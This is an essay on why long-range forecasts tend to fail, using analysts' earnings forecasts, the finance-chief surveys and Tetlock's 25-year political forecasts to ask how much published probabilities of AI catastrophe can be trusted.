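# What the Failure of Long-Range Forecasts Says About AI Catastrophe Probabilities

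## Long-range point estimates and the probability of AI catastrophe

A point estimate is a forecast given as a single number, without a range. Stock analysts make one when they write that a company's earnings will grow 20% a year over the next three to five years, and AI researchers and professional forecasters make one when they say how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe before 2100. Catastrophe here means very large harm, though surveys set different thresholds, up to human extinction. Both estimates are long-horizon forecasts, which look several years to several decades ahead, but they differ in how their accuracy can be tested.

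Analysts' growth forecasts can be checked within five years, and there are a great many of them. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) sorted American companies by the earnings growth analysts expected, then looked up their actual growth. For each starting year, they could calculate five-year growth for an average of more than 1,100 surviving companies. In the group with the highest forecasts, the median forecast was 22.4% a year, but the median company grew 9.5% a year.

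Nobody can run that check on a probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, because there will be only one outcome, and it will come too late to help the people who had to act on the estimate. Published estimates also vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of worried participants put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, put it at 0.38%.

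Researchers have measured in some detail how the analysts' forecasts go wrong. It is much less clear how far those findings apply to estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, and working that out requires distinguishing between different meanings of "overconfident."

### What "10%" means

Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) explain in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* that theorists have long disagreed about what a probability is. Some define it as a long-run frequency, which applies only to similar events that keep recurring at a stable rate, while others define it as a degree of belief. AI catastrophes don't recur at a stable rate, so "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" has to be a subjective probability, meaning a measure of how strongly somebody believes the catastrophe will happen.

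We can interpret a probability of AI catastrophe as betting odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a 10% probability is 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Assuming the bet could be settled, someone who believes 10% should be equally willing to stake $1 to win $9 if the catastrophe happens or $9 to win $1 if it doesn't. Statisticians often use the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, because it separates small probabilities more clearly. For example, 0.1% and 1% look almost alike on a percentage scale, but their log-odds are about −6.9 and −4.6.

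A subjective probability also combines two kinds of uncertainty. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, you would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. Part of your uncertainty comes from the roll, and part comes from not knowing the hidden faces. The true chance is 1/6 if they are all blank and 4/6 if they all have stars. Lohn thinks ignorance is by far the larger part in the case of AI. That seems right, but you can't tell from the probability alone, because someone with a detailed model of the risk and someone who knows almost nothing about it can both say 10%.

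A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Someone who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 can point out, if none happens, that they thought this 90% likely, and if one does happen, that they said it was possible.

A century without catastrophe would be only weak evidence about whose estimate was closer. Of the two groups whose estimates differed by a factor of 250, the sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 0.999 and the worried group gave it 0.75. A safe century would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the sceptics' estimate by 0.999/0.75, or about 1.33. Someone who began undecided between the two groups would then favour the sceptics by 57 to 43. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds in favour of the worried group's estimate by 250, although nobody would be left to use that evidence if the catastrophe were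 extinction.

### Calibration and the Brier score

People can check a large collection of forecasts for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events a forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten should occur. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) points out that, strictly, the observed fraction approaches the stated probability only as the number of forecasts grows without limit. In practice, a few hundred events are enough. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), which discusses medical risk models, cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not. If one patient in ten has the event, that means following about 2,000 people.

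Some forecasters judge their own uncertainty well. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US defence research agency, describes studies of weather forecasters who gave ranges for the next day's temperature. The temperature fell outside those ranges about as often as the forecasters had said it would. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to repetition and feedback, since the same patterns recur and the forecaster learns each time what followed. Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has no repeated cases or feedback to learn from.

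A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Tannenbaum and colleagues give the example of a person who assigns a 50% chance of winning to every baseball team picked at random, which is well calibrated but tells you nothing about any particular game. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

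The Brier score works well for everyday events but badly for rare ones. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event and reports it. The other knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. It would take something like a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score.

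That figure assumes the two forecasters are given different sets of events, so luck outweighs the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, the figure would fall to tens of thousands, by a rough calculation. Few people will answer that many questions about politics or technology in a lifetime, so the essay is still right that an excellent record on ordinary questions is almost no guide to whether somebody's 1% should have been one in a million.

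### Bias, noise and two kinds of overconfidence

Suppose events of some type happen 10% of the time. Three forecasters who estimate 18%, 20% and 22% share a bias, because they all err in the same direction. If three others estimate 2%, 9% and 19%, their average is 10%, but their estimates are noisy. Noise is scatter between forecasters, or between one forecaster's estimates on different occasions.

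Comparing estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe shows how much they differ, though some of the spread may come from forecasters knowing different things. Detecting bias requires outcomes, so a bias that all the forecasters share, in either direction, could go unnoticed indefinitely.

Overconfidence is a separate matter, and psychologists have used the word for several things. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call one of these overprecision, which for a forecaster means giving ranges that are too narrow. If an analyst gives 90% ranges for the growth of 20 companies, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true figure. If only nine do, the analyst is overprecise, even if the ranges are neither too high nor too low on average. Moore and Healy report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the right answer less than half the time, so nine out of 20 is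 a realistic result.

Overconfidence gets worse as people know less. Kahneman and Tversky asked people for 98% ranges for two air distances that are nearly equal. The true distance should have fallen outside the ranges 2% of the time, but it did so 15% of the time for London to Tel Aviv and 28% of the time for New Delhi to Peking, which the respondents knew less about. They widened their ranges for the less familiar route, but not by enough. Soll, Palley and colleagues similarly conclude in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people know they are ignorant but don't know how to account for it in their answers.

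Point forecasts are overextreme when they lie further from the average than the outcomes justify, whatever ranges accompany them. For example, a forecaster might give 100 cases an 18% chance each and another 100 cases a 2% chance each, and then 12 events happen in the first group and 8 in the second. The forecasts show no overall bias, because they average 10% and 10% of the events happened. The forecaster also correctly identified the riskier group. But the forecasts were eight percentage points from the average, while the actual rates were only two points from it.

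Medical statisticians check for this with a "calibration slope", which equals 1 when forecasts have the right spread and falls below 1 when they are too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease, built on patients from 18 centres, that had a slope of 0.63 when tested in Innsbruck. *Perioperative risk scores* gives a more extreme illustration, in which a model puts some patients near 100% when 75% of them have the event, and others near 0% when 25% do.

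A forecaster can commit one fault without the other. An analyst who expects 22% growth, with a range from −20% to +60%, may well have avoided overprecision, but 22% may still be far too high for that kind of company.

Overextremity is measured from the event's usual frequency, which may be far from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one even though it is closer to 50%. AI catastrophe has no usual frequency, so we can't say which forecasts of it are extreme. A 25% forecast is extreme if the sensible starting figure is around 0.1%, but if that figure is around 25%, the extreme forecast is 0.1%.

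Some evidence suggests that people make more extreme forecasts when they treat an event as a one-off. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 75 basketball fans about upcoming games. Fans who read only that Chicago would play Detroit on March 21st gave Chicago a 72% chance on average. Fans who also read the dates of two other games between the same teams gave 63% for the same game. AI catastrophe is among the most one-off events that people forecast, but the study does not show whether the effect would raise or lower an estimate of its probability, because the games were fairly even contests and the study measured distance from 50%.

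### Mean reversion and shrinkage

Suppose the average mark on an exam is 60 and one student gets 90. Some of that is knowledge and some is luck, such as the right topics coming up or a couple of good guesses. On a second paper of the same difficulty, the student will still have the knowledge but probably not the luck, so the best guess is a mark below 90. If marks on the two papers have a correlation of 0.6 and the same spread, the best guess is 60 + 0.6 × 30, or 78. For a student who got 30, it is 42. This is mean reversion, the tendency of unusually high or low values to be followed by values nearer the average. It happens even if the top student studies just as hard for the second paper, and it doesn't narrow the overall spread of marks, because other students will be lucky on the second paper.

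Unusually high marks tend to be followed by marks closer to the average, so a teacher who predicts 90 on the second paper because a student scored 90 on the first will, on average, predict too high a mark. Kahneman and Tversky write that companies that did exceptionally well last year will also probably have somewhat disappointing results this year, on average.

Why do forecasters miss this? Kahneman and Tversky's answer is that people match the prediction to the impression. An editor who likes a manuscript better than 19 out of 20 others predicts sales in the top 5%, as though liking a book and selling it were the same thing. Their remedy is shrinkage, which means moving a forecast part of the way towards an average or other anchor:

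corrected forecast = average + ρ × (first forecast − average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes. Suppose the editor predicts sales of 12,000 copies and books of that kind sell 4,000 on average. If the editor has no records to calculate ρ from, they can estimate how often they would pick the better seller out of two manuscripts. If they estimate 80%, a rough substitute for ρ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. If the editor had no ability to predict sales, ρ would be zero and the corrected forecast for every book would be 4,000.

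Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that someone who shrinks every forecast toward the average will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They argue that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many others. That is a good answer for an editor, but a less satisfying one when the exceptional case is a catastrophe, because one miss may do more harm than many false alarms. Kahneman and Tversky also say that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

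### Base rates and reference classes

Shrinkage requires an average to shrink towards. For a yes-or-no event, that average is the base rate, which is how often the event happens in a group of comparable cases. Someone has to choose this group, called the reference class. For a new novel, it might be the author's earlier books, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. A broad class supplies plenty of data about books that may not resemble the new one, while a narrow class contains more similar books but supplies less data.

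People tend to neglect base rates even when they have them. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told one group of subjects that a set of 100 personality sketches described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Both groups read the same few sketches and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. Because the starting odds were 70/30 for one group and 30/70 for the other, their final odds should have differed by a factor of about 5.4, whatever the sketches contained. The groups' average answers were 55% and 50%, so their odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2. For one sketch that contained nothing to suggest either profession, the median answer in both groups was 50%. When subjects got no sketch, they used the base rate correctly.

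Those subjects had a base rate and ignored it. For AI catastrophe, it is hard to say which base rate a forecaster should use. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* dismisses the reference classes people have proposed, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, as uninformative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The essay concedes that every choice of reference class involves intuition, so AI forecasts differ from others in degree.

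Kahneman and Tversky described a milder form of this difficulty in 1977. In long-term forecasting, the relevant distribution always lies in the future, so forecasters have to approximate it from present data and a guess about trends. The approximation is good for five-year forecasts of a company's earnings, because five-year results already exist for thousands of other companies.

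## How long-term earnings forecasts fail

Chan and colleagues took long-term forecasts from IBES, a database that combines brokerage analysts' estimates into a consensus for each company. At the end of each year from 1982 to 1998, they sorted American companies into fifths by that consensus, then followed the companies' earnings per share. The table gives the median forecast for each fifth and the median growth that followed, in percent per year, averaged over the starting years.

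| Companies, by forecast | Forecast growth | Actual, first year | Actual, three years | Actual, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 6.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Second | 10.2 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Third | 12.3 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Fourth | 15.1 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Highest fifth | 22.4 | 18.3 | 11.5 | 9.5 |

Analysts ranked the groups roughly correctly, but their forecasts were too high for every group, and the differences in growth between groups shrank over time. They expected the top fifth to outgrow the bottom fifth by 16.4 percentage points a year. The actual gap was 13.2 points in the first year, 8.4 over three years and 7.5 over five. Long-term forecasts are supposed to cover three to five years, so the three- and five-year figures are the fairer test.

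Fast growth in earnings rarely lasts. Using data going back to 1951, Chan and colleagues found that about 3% of companies had profits that grew faster than the median for five years in a row. If each year's result were a coin toss, the figure would be (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. Sales growth was somewhat more persistent, but this didn't lead to persistent growth in profits.

### Survivorship and dividends

Even the 7.5-point gap probably makes the analysts look better than they were. Chan and colleagues could calculate five-year growth only for companies that still existed after five years. In the top fifth, an average of 849 companies survived the first year and 526 survived the fifth, a loss of 38%, compared with 23% in the middle fifth. If the companies that disappeared were mostly doing badly, the 9.5% overstates how fast the top fifth grew. The 9.5% also leaves out 170 of the 526 survivors because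 they started with a loss, and a growth rate can't be calculated from a negative number.

Dividends explain much of the 7.5-point gap. A company that pays out most of its profit has less to reinvest, so its earnings per share tend to grow more slowly. The median dividend yield was 6.0% in the bottom fifth, where about a quarter of the companies were utilities, and 0.1% in the top fifth. If all shares offered the same total return from dividends and growth, that difference would make the top fifth grow 5.9 points faster. An investor could therefore have predicted most of the gap from published dividend yields, without analysts' forecasts.

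Chan and colleagues also combined the forecasts with eight other predictors, including dividend yield, past sales growth and research spending. All nine explained about 3% of the variation in five-year earnings growth, and the analysts' forecasts did not contribute significantly in the statistical sense. Research spending was a better predictor. Companies that spent 10% of their sales on research grew about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than companies that spent nothing on it.

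To avoid dropping any companies, Chan and colleagues then treated each fifth as an investment fund, with more money in larger companies. When a company disappeared, they moved its money into the fund's other companies. Earnings grew 11.3% a year in the top fund and 8.0% in the bottom one, a gap of only 3.3 points. This method also has a weakness, because over time the fund can build up large holdings in a few fast-growing survivors.

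### How far to shrink an analyst's forecast

The top and bottom fifths show roughly how much shrinkage these forecasts needed. The actual gap between them divided by the forecast gap is 7.5/16.4, or about 0.46, so for every extra percentage point of growth that analysts predicted, companies delivered a little less than half a point.

Shrinking the forecasts towards their own average would still have left them too high on average. A simple average of the five medians is 13.2% for the forecasts and 6.5% for actual growth. For a forecast of 20%, shrinking towards the average forecast gives 13.2 + 0.46 × 6.8, or about 16.3%. Adding the same adjusted difference to average actual growth gives 6.5 + 0.46 × 6.8, or about 9.6%.

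The same averages show how much of the error was bias and how much was overextremity. Forecasts for the top fifth were 12.9 points too high. Bias accounts for 6.7 of those points, the difference between the average forecast of 13.2% and average actual growth of 6.5%. Overextremity accounts for the other 6.2, because analysts put the group 9.2 points above the average forecast but it grew only 3.0 points faster than average. In the bottom fifth, the two faults partly cancelled out. Overextremity made those forecasts 2.7 points too low and bias made them 6.7 points too high, leaving them 4.0 points too high.

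The slope of 0.46 is only illustrative, because it comes from the medians of the two end groups, not from a regression fitted to individual companies. It also depends heavily on the bottom fifth. Between the second-lowest fifth and the top fifth, the forecast gap was 12.2 points and the actual gap was 3.0 points, a slope of about 0.25. The problems with survivorship and dividends also suggest that 0.46 overstates the analysts' accuracy.

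### Share returns and overreaction to news

The economist Rafael La Porta found in 1996 that shares in the companies with the highest growth forecasts earned poor returns. Between 1982 and 1991, shares in the companies with the lowest forecasts beat them by about 20 percentage points a year. If investors had discounted the analysts' optimism, the shares with the highest forecasts would have been reasonably priced and earned ordinary returns.

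La Porta and three co-authors later extended the comparison to 2015 in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli et al., 2018). Analysts expected earnings to grow 38% a year in the top tenth of companies, ranked by forecast growth, and 4% a year in the bottom tenth. Over the following year, shares in the top tenth returned 3% and those in the bottom tenth returned 15%.

Shares in the top tenth were riskier by the usual measure, since they moved more with the market and did worse when it fell, so safety doesn't seem to explain their low returns. However, the difference in returns stops being statistically significant after a further adjustment for profitability. Bordalo and colleagues reply that such adjustments don't necessarily measure risk.

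Companies usually reached the top tenth after a run of success. Their earnings per share had risen 56% over the previous three years, while earnings in the bottom tenth had fallen 8%. Growth in the top tenth then slowed to about 11% a year, less than a third of what analysts had forecast. Analysts cut their forecasts for these companies, most sharply in the first year, and raised those for the bottom tenth. Shares in the top tenth also did badly around earnings announcements, which suggests that investors had shared the analysts' optimism.

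Bordalo and colleagues think the cause is that analysts overreact to news. When a company reports excellent results, it becomes more likely to be the next Google. That possibility comes to mind easily, so analysts overestimate its probability, even though very few companies grow that successful. This is a kind of base-rate neglect, like ignoring how many engineers were in the group. The analysts are right that the top tenth contains more future stars than other groups, but they expect too many.

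The model can be written in one line. After an earnings surprise, an analyst should revise their estimate of the company's lasting earning power by

K × surprise

where K is the fraction of a surprise that, on average, reflects a lasting change and not luck. An analyst who overreacts revises by K × (1 + θ) × surprise. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that K is about 0.76 and θ is about 0.9. If earnings come in 10% above expectations, the analyst should raise the estimate by about 7.6% but actually raises it by about 14.4%.

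θ was estimated without any data on share returns, yet the model produced a return gap of 9.1 points between the bottom and top tenths of companies, not far from the actual 12. The model is less accurate for the bottom tenth, where it predicts that analysts will be too pessimistic, but analysts' forecasts for those companies were also too high. Overreaction can explain why forecasts are too spread out, but not why nearly all of them are too high.

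Analysts make some allowance for mean reversion, the tendency of unusual results not to last, but they don't adjust enough. Bordalo and colleagues found that analysts lower their highest forecasts even without bad news and raise their lowest ones even without good news. Someone who simply projected past growth forward would do neither. And 31% of the companies in the top tenth were losing money, so analysts who forecast rapid growth for them must have expected a recovery.

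The market as a whole shows a similar pattern. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2023) combined the long-term forecasts for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the combined forecast was high, the market tended to do badly over the next five years. The forecast explained 25% of the variation in five-year returns, compared with 3% for forecasts of growth over the next year. This relationship is strong, but the data cover fewer than eight separate five-year periods, with the dot-com boom and bust in the middle.

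Overoptimism may also affect how companies invest. *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, which uses the same kind of forecast, describes an investment boom that follows high growth forecasts and reverses sharply two years later, as growth disappoints.

### Information, bias and noise

The usual test for overreaction compares changes in a forecast with the errors that follow. If growth tends to fall short of a forecast after analysts raise it, they probably raised it too much. Bordalo and colleagues found that for every 10 points analysts had added to a company's growth forecast over three years, growth over the next four years fell short by an extra 2.8 points a year.

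Noise can produce the same result. Suppose an analyst's forecast is three points too high today for no particular reason. It will look like an upward revision from last year's forecast, and growth will probably fall short of it. The test will then indicate overreaction, although the analyst was not reacting to anything. *Noise in Expectations* (De Silva and Thesmar, 2024) shows that if noise increases with the forecast horizon, this effect alone can make analysts appear to underreact in short-term forecasts and overreact in long-term ones.

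Noise probably doesn't fully explain the errors. In their study of the S&P 500, Bordalo and colleagues could predict errors in the long-term forecasts from earlier news about companies' performance. Purely random errors would be unrelated to that news.

To measure noise separately, de Silva and Thesmar compared analysts with a statistical forecast. De Silva and Thesmar (2021), an earlier draft of the paper, describes the method. They used machine learning to predict American companies' earnings one, two and three years ahead from published accounts and share prices. They then broke down the difference in accuracy:

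analyst's error = statistical error − information advantage + bias + noise

Each error is a mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The information advantage is the value of information that analysts have and the statistical model doesn't use, such as what they learned from talking to a company's managers. Bias is the part of the analysts' error that someone with the same information could have predicted, and noise is the part that no one could have predicted from it.

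An analyst is more accurate than a statistical forecast only if the analyst's extra information removes more error than bias and noise add. In a hypothetical example, the statistical forecast has an error of 100. If the analyst's information reduces that error by 30, while bias adds 10 and noise adds 5, the analyst's error is 85. If the information reduces it by only 10, while bias adds 25 and noise adds 15, the analyst's error is 130.

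In their published paper, de Silva and Thesmar report that analysts' forecasts beat statistical ones in the short run but lose to them in the long run. As the horizon lengthens, the analysts' information advantage shrinks rapidly, while their bias and noise grow strongly. This is plausible, since a conversation with a finance director might tell an analyst a lot about this year's profits but very little about profits three years from now.

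Combining the two kinds of forecast shrinks the analyst's forecast towards the statistical one. In the draft, de Silva and Thesmar estimated that this reduced the analysts' mean squared error by about 10% at short horizons and about 33% at longer ones. Using the consensus of more analysts also reduced noise, but some remained however many analysts there were, possibly because analysts share some of their noise.

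### Overreaction at longer horizons

*Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) examined earnings forecasts made between 2007 and 2025 and found that analysts overreacted when they raised long-term forecasts. When they raised the consensus forecast for three or more years ahead, earnings fell short of the new forecast by about 29 cents for each dollar of the increase. For forecasts one or two years ahead, earnings beat the new forecast by about 3 cents per dollar, so analysts had raised it slightly too little.

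Analysts' forecasts of companies' capital spending also shifted toward overreaction at longer horizons, but analysts overreacted even in the short-term forecasts. Those who had followed a company for longer were less prone to underreact when forecasting earnings but more prone to overreact when forecasting capital spending. Banerjee and colleagues used the same kind of test as Bordalo and colleagues, so noise could explain part of the pattern.

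Economic forecasters show the same pattern as analysts. *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) studied professional forecasts of economic growth, inflation, consumption and investment in 89 countries. Forecasters revised their predictions too little at horizons of a year or less and too much at two years or more.

Halperin and Mazlish also tested directly for overextremity by checking whether unusually high forecasts turned out too high and unusually low ones too low. Both were true at every horizon, and the problem was worse at longer horizons. It was more than twice as severe for forecasts six to ten years ahead as for forecasts five years ahead. These forecasts were averages across many professionals, so a few people with extreme opinions can't explain the result.

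### Finance chiefs' 80% ranges

Analysts publish their long-term growth forecasts as point estimates, so nobody can tell from them whether analysts are overprecise. Chief financial officers, however, have given ranges in a long-running Duke University survey. They forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year, then give a low figure that they think the return has a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that they think it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The two figures make an 80% range.

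*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of one-year stock market returns that finance chiefs made between 2001 and 2011. Each forecast gave a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but the return fell inside it only 36% of the time. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide. A range covering the middle 80% of past one-year returns would have been about 42 points wide, and only 3.4% of the finance chiefs gave a wider one.

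These were one-year forecasts, so they are not direct evidence about long-horizon forecasts. The survey also asked for ranges for the average annual return over ten years, which were also too narrow, but less so. So overprecision doesn't necessarily get worse with horizon the way overreaction seems to.

The 13,300 forecasts covered only about ten years of market returns, including the 2008 crash. None of the 280 finance chiefs who answered the survey in early 2008 gave a range that included the following year's return. But the crash can't be the main explanation. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added surveys from late 2011 to 2017, and in these the ranges contained the actual return just 24% of the time.

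The finance chiefs predicted an average return of about 5.0% over the whole period, which matched the market's actual average, so their point forecasts were not biased. But they badly misjudged how far returns would differ from that average.

The people surveyed learned only a little from their mistakes. Boutros and colleagues followed those who answered the survey repeatedly and found that they widened their next range by about 15% after a miss. Since the ranges had been only 12.3 points wide, this added about two points, when they needed to add almost 30. People widened their ranges by three points after their first miss, but by their ninth they had stopped widening them. The people whose ranges were worst to begin with adjusted the least, by about 3%.

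Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model of learning. Someone who is sure that the market doesn't vary much will treat a surprising year as bad luck and hardly change their mind. Each new year also counts for less as they gain experience. The weather forecasters who gave accurate temperature ranges could check them every day, while a finance chief has to wait a year to check each forecast.

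### Incentives or honest error

Analysts have incentives to be optimistic. Many work for brokerages, which earn commissions when clients trade and may earn fees from the companies their analysts cover. Chan and colleagues report that in mid-2001, analysts expected average long-term growth of about 18% from American companies and 11% from companies of similar size elsewhere. They suggest that American analysts' closer ties to investment banking may explain the difference, but a comparison at one date can't rule out that American companies had better prospects.

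Incentives also affect which analysts publish long-range forecasts. Balashov and Pisciotta (2022), in *Long-Horizon Forecasts*, argue that analysts publish them partly to attract attention. Analysts at smaller, less prestigious brokerages were more likely to publish them. At brokerages that valued publicity, analysts who published them were less likely to lose their jobs. The published forecasts may therefore not represent what analysts as a whole believe, although this doesn't show that they are too high.

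Rewards for optimism would explain a shared upward bias fairly well. They explain overextremity less easily, because an analyst who wanted to please everyone could add five points to every forecast. The rewards may be greatest for praising fast-growing companies, which would push the highest forecasts up the most. But investors, who were risking money on their opinions, also overpaid for these companies.

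People who had no companies to please also overreacted in a large randomised experiment. *Overreaction in Expectations*, by Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, reports that participants predicting numbers from a random process with fixed rules overreacted to the most recent number, and more so when forecasting further ahead. The finance chiefs had no obvious reason to give narrow ranges in a survey either, and they also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects.

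The most likely answer is that both causes matter, with incentives contributing more to the bias and honest error contributing more to the overextremity. They can also work together. Banerjee and colleagues assume that an analyst wants to be accurate and also wants to stay close to other analysts. They write the analyst's payoff as

−(forecast − outcome)² − ρ × (forecast − consensus)²

Here ρ measures how much the analyst cares about staying close to the consensus, not the correlation in the shrinkage formula. Analysts in this model also enjoy believing that their information is good. When results arrive soon and employers check them, indulging that belief hurts the analysts, so they stay cautious and underreact. When results are years away, it does them little harm, so they trust their information too much and overreact.

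On this account, analysts make bad long-range forecasts because they face little penalty for being wrong, even if they aren't rewarded for optimism. The theory fits the change from underreaction to overreaction as the horizon lengthens, but Banerjee and colleagues inferred the weaker penalty from the longer horizon and did not measure it.

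## How long-range forecasts fare outside finance

Researchers can check analysts' growth forecasts against company accounts within five years, and they have thousands of forecasts to score. Long-range forecasts about politics and technology are much harder to learn from. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that makes such forecasts about its own grants, wanted to know how accurately people had forecast events ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives seven reasons why the funder could learn so little from past attempts.

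### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". They didn't define "reliable", and it's unclear whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would have counted as "high-IQ".

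Even a precise forecast is hard to check if nobody kept the right statistics. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. People who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over.

The scoring method can also make a nearly accurate forecast count as wrong. A study of old forecasts, funded by Open Philanthropy, treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, about three points higher. But the employment rate had already reached 55% in 1985, so the study marked the forecast wrong for being five years late.

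Most of the old forecasts gave no probabilities, so it is impossible to check their calibration. Verbal estimates are a poor substitute because they can be misread. In 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against.

Without a baseline, a good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody connected with even the best-known studies seems to have checked the results later. Banerjee and colleagues attribute analysts' long-range errors to a similarly weak penalty for being wrong.

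Two of Open Philanthropy's reasons would apply even if every forecast were precise and easy to check. Few researchers designed their studies to show why some forecasters did better than others, and a study's questions may be easier or harder than the ones a funder faces.

Open Philanthropy thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions in the 1980s and waited to see which came true. By his measure, experts' forecasts for the next year or two accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer forecasts, mostly for three to five years ahead, accounted for about 13%. This decline is smaller than Tetlock suggested when he later wrote that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

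### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Tetlock had also asked some people for forecasts 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them. The study covers two subjects that change slowly, chosen to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

The first subject was nuclear weapons. In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters were given a list of 21 possible nuclear powers, such as Pakistan, Iran and Brazil. They estimated the probability that each would carry out a test explosion and then officially declare that it had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. Across the two lists, five of the 42 possible declarations happened within 25 years. Pakistan and North Korea account for four because they were on both lists, and India accounts for the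 fifth.

Forecasters made predictions about the second subject, borders, only in 1997. They gave the probability that each of 40 borders or countries would change through secession, war or negotiation. Nine did so within 25 years, including Sudan, which split in two, and the border between Russia and Ukraine.

The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts on a subject if they said they had worked or written on it. That made four nuclear experts in the first group and 11 in the second, along with nine border experts. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

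The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column is the score for predicting no change every time.

| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Other forecasters | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
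| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

These forecasters clearly had some skill at predicting events 25 years ahead. They even beat a rule that gave every case the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. At 25 years, that rule would have scored 0.10 for nuclear weapons and 0.17 for borders.

Expertise improved forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons but not forecasts about border changes. For countries that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from the other forecasters. For borders that changed, the experts' average was 37% and the others' was 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind border changes.

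Border forecasts also got worse faster, with Brier scores rising by about 0.005 for each extra year of horizon, compared with 0.002 for forecasts about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues extended these trends and found that border forecasts would become no better than saying 50% every time at horizons of a little more than 50 years. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the three horizons used to fit the curve.

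Looking 25 years ahead, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about six percentage points on average and underestimated border changes by about three. Most of the nuclear forecasts came from the same people who underestimated border changes, so these forecasters were not simply alarmists. Stock analysts, by contrast, overestimated growth for every group of companies.

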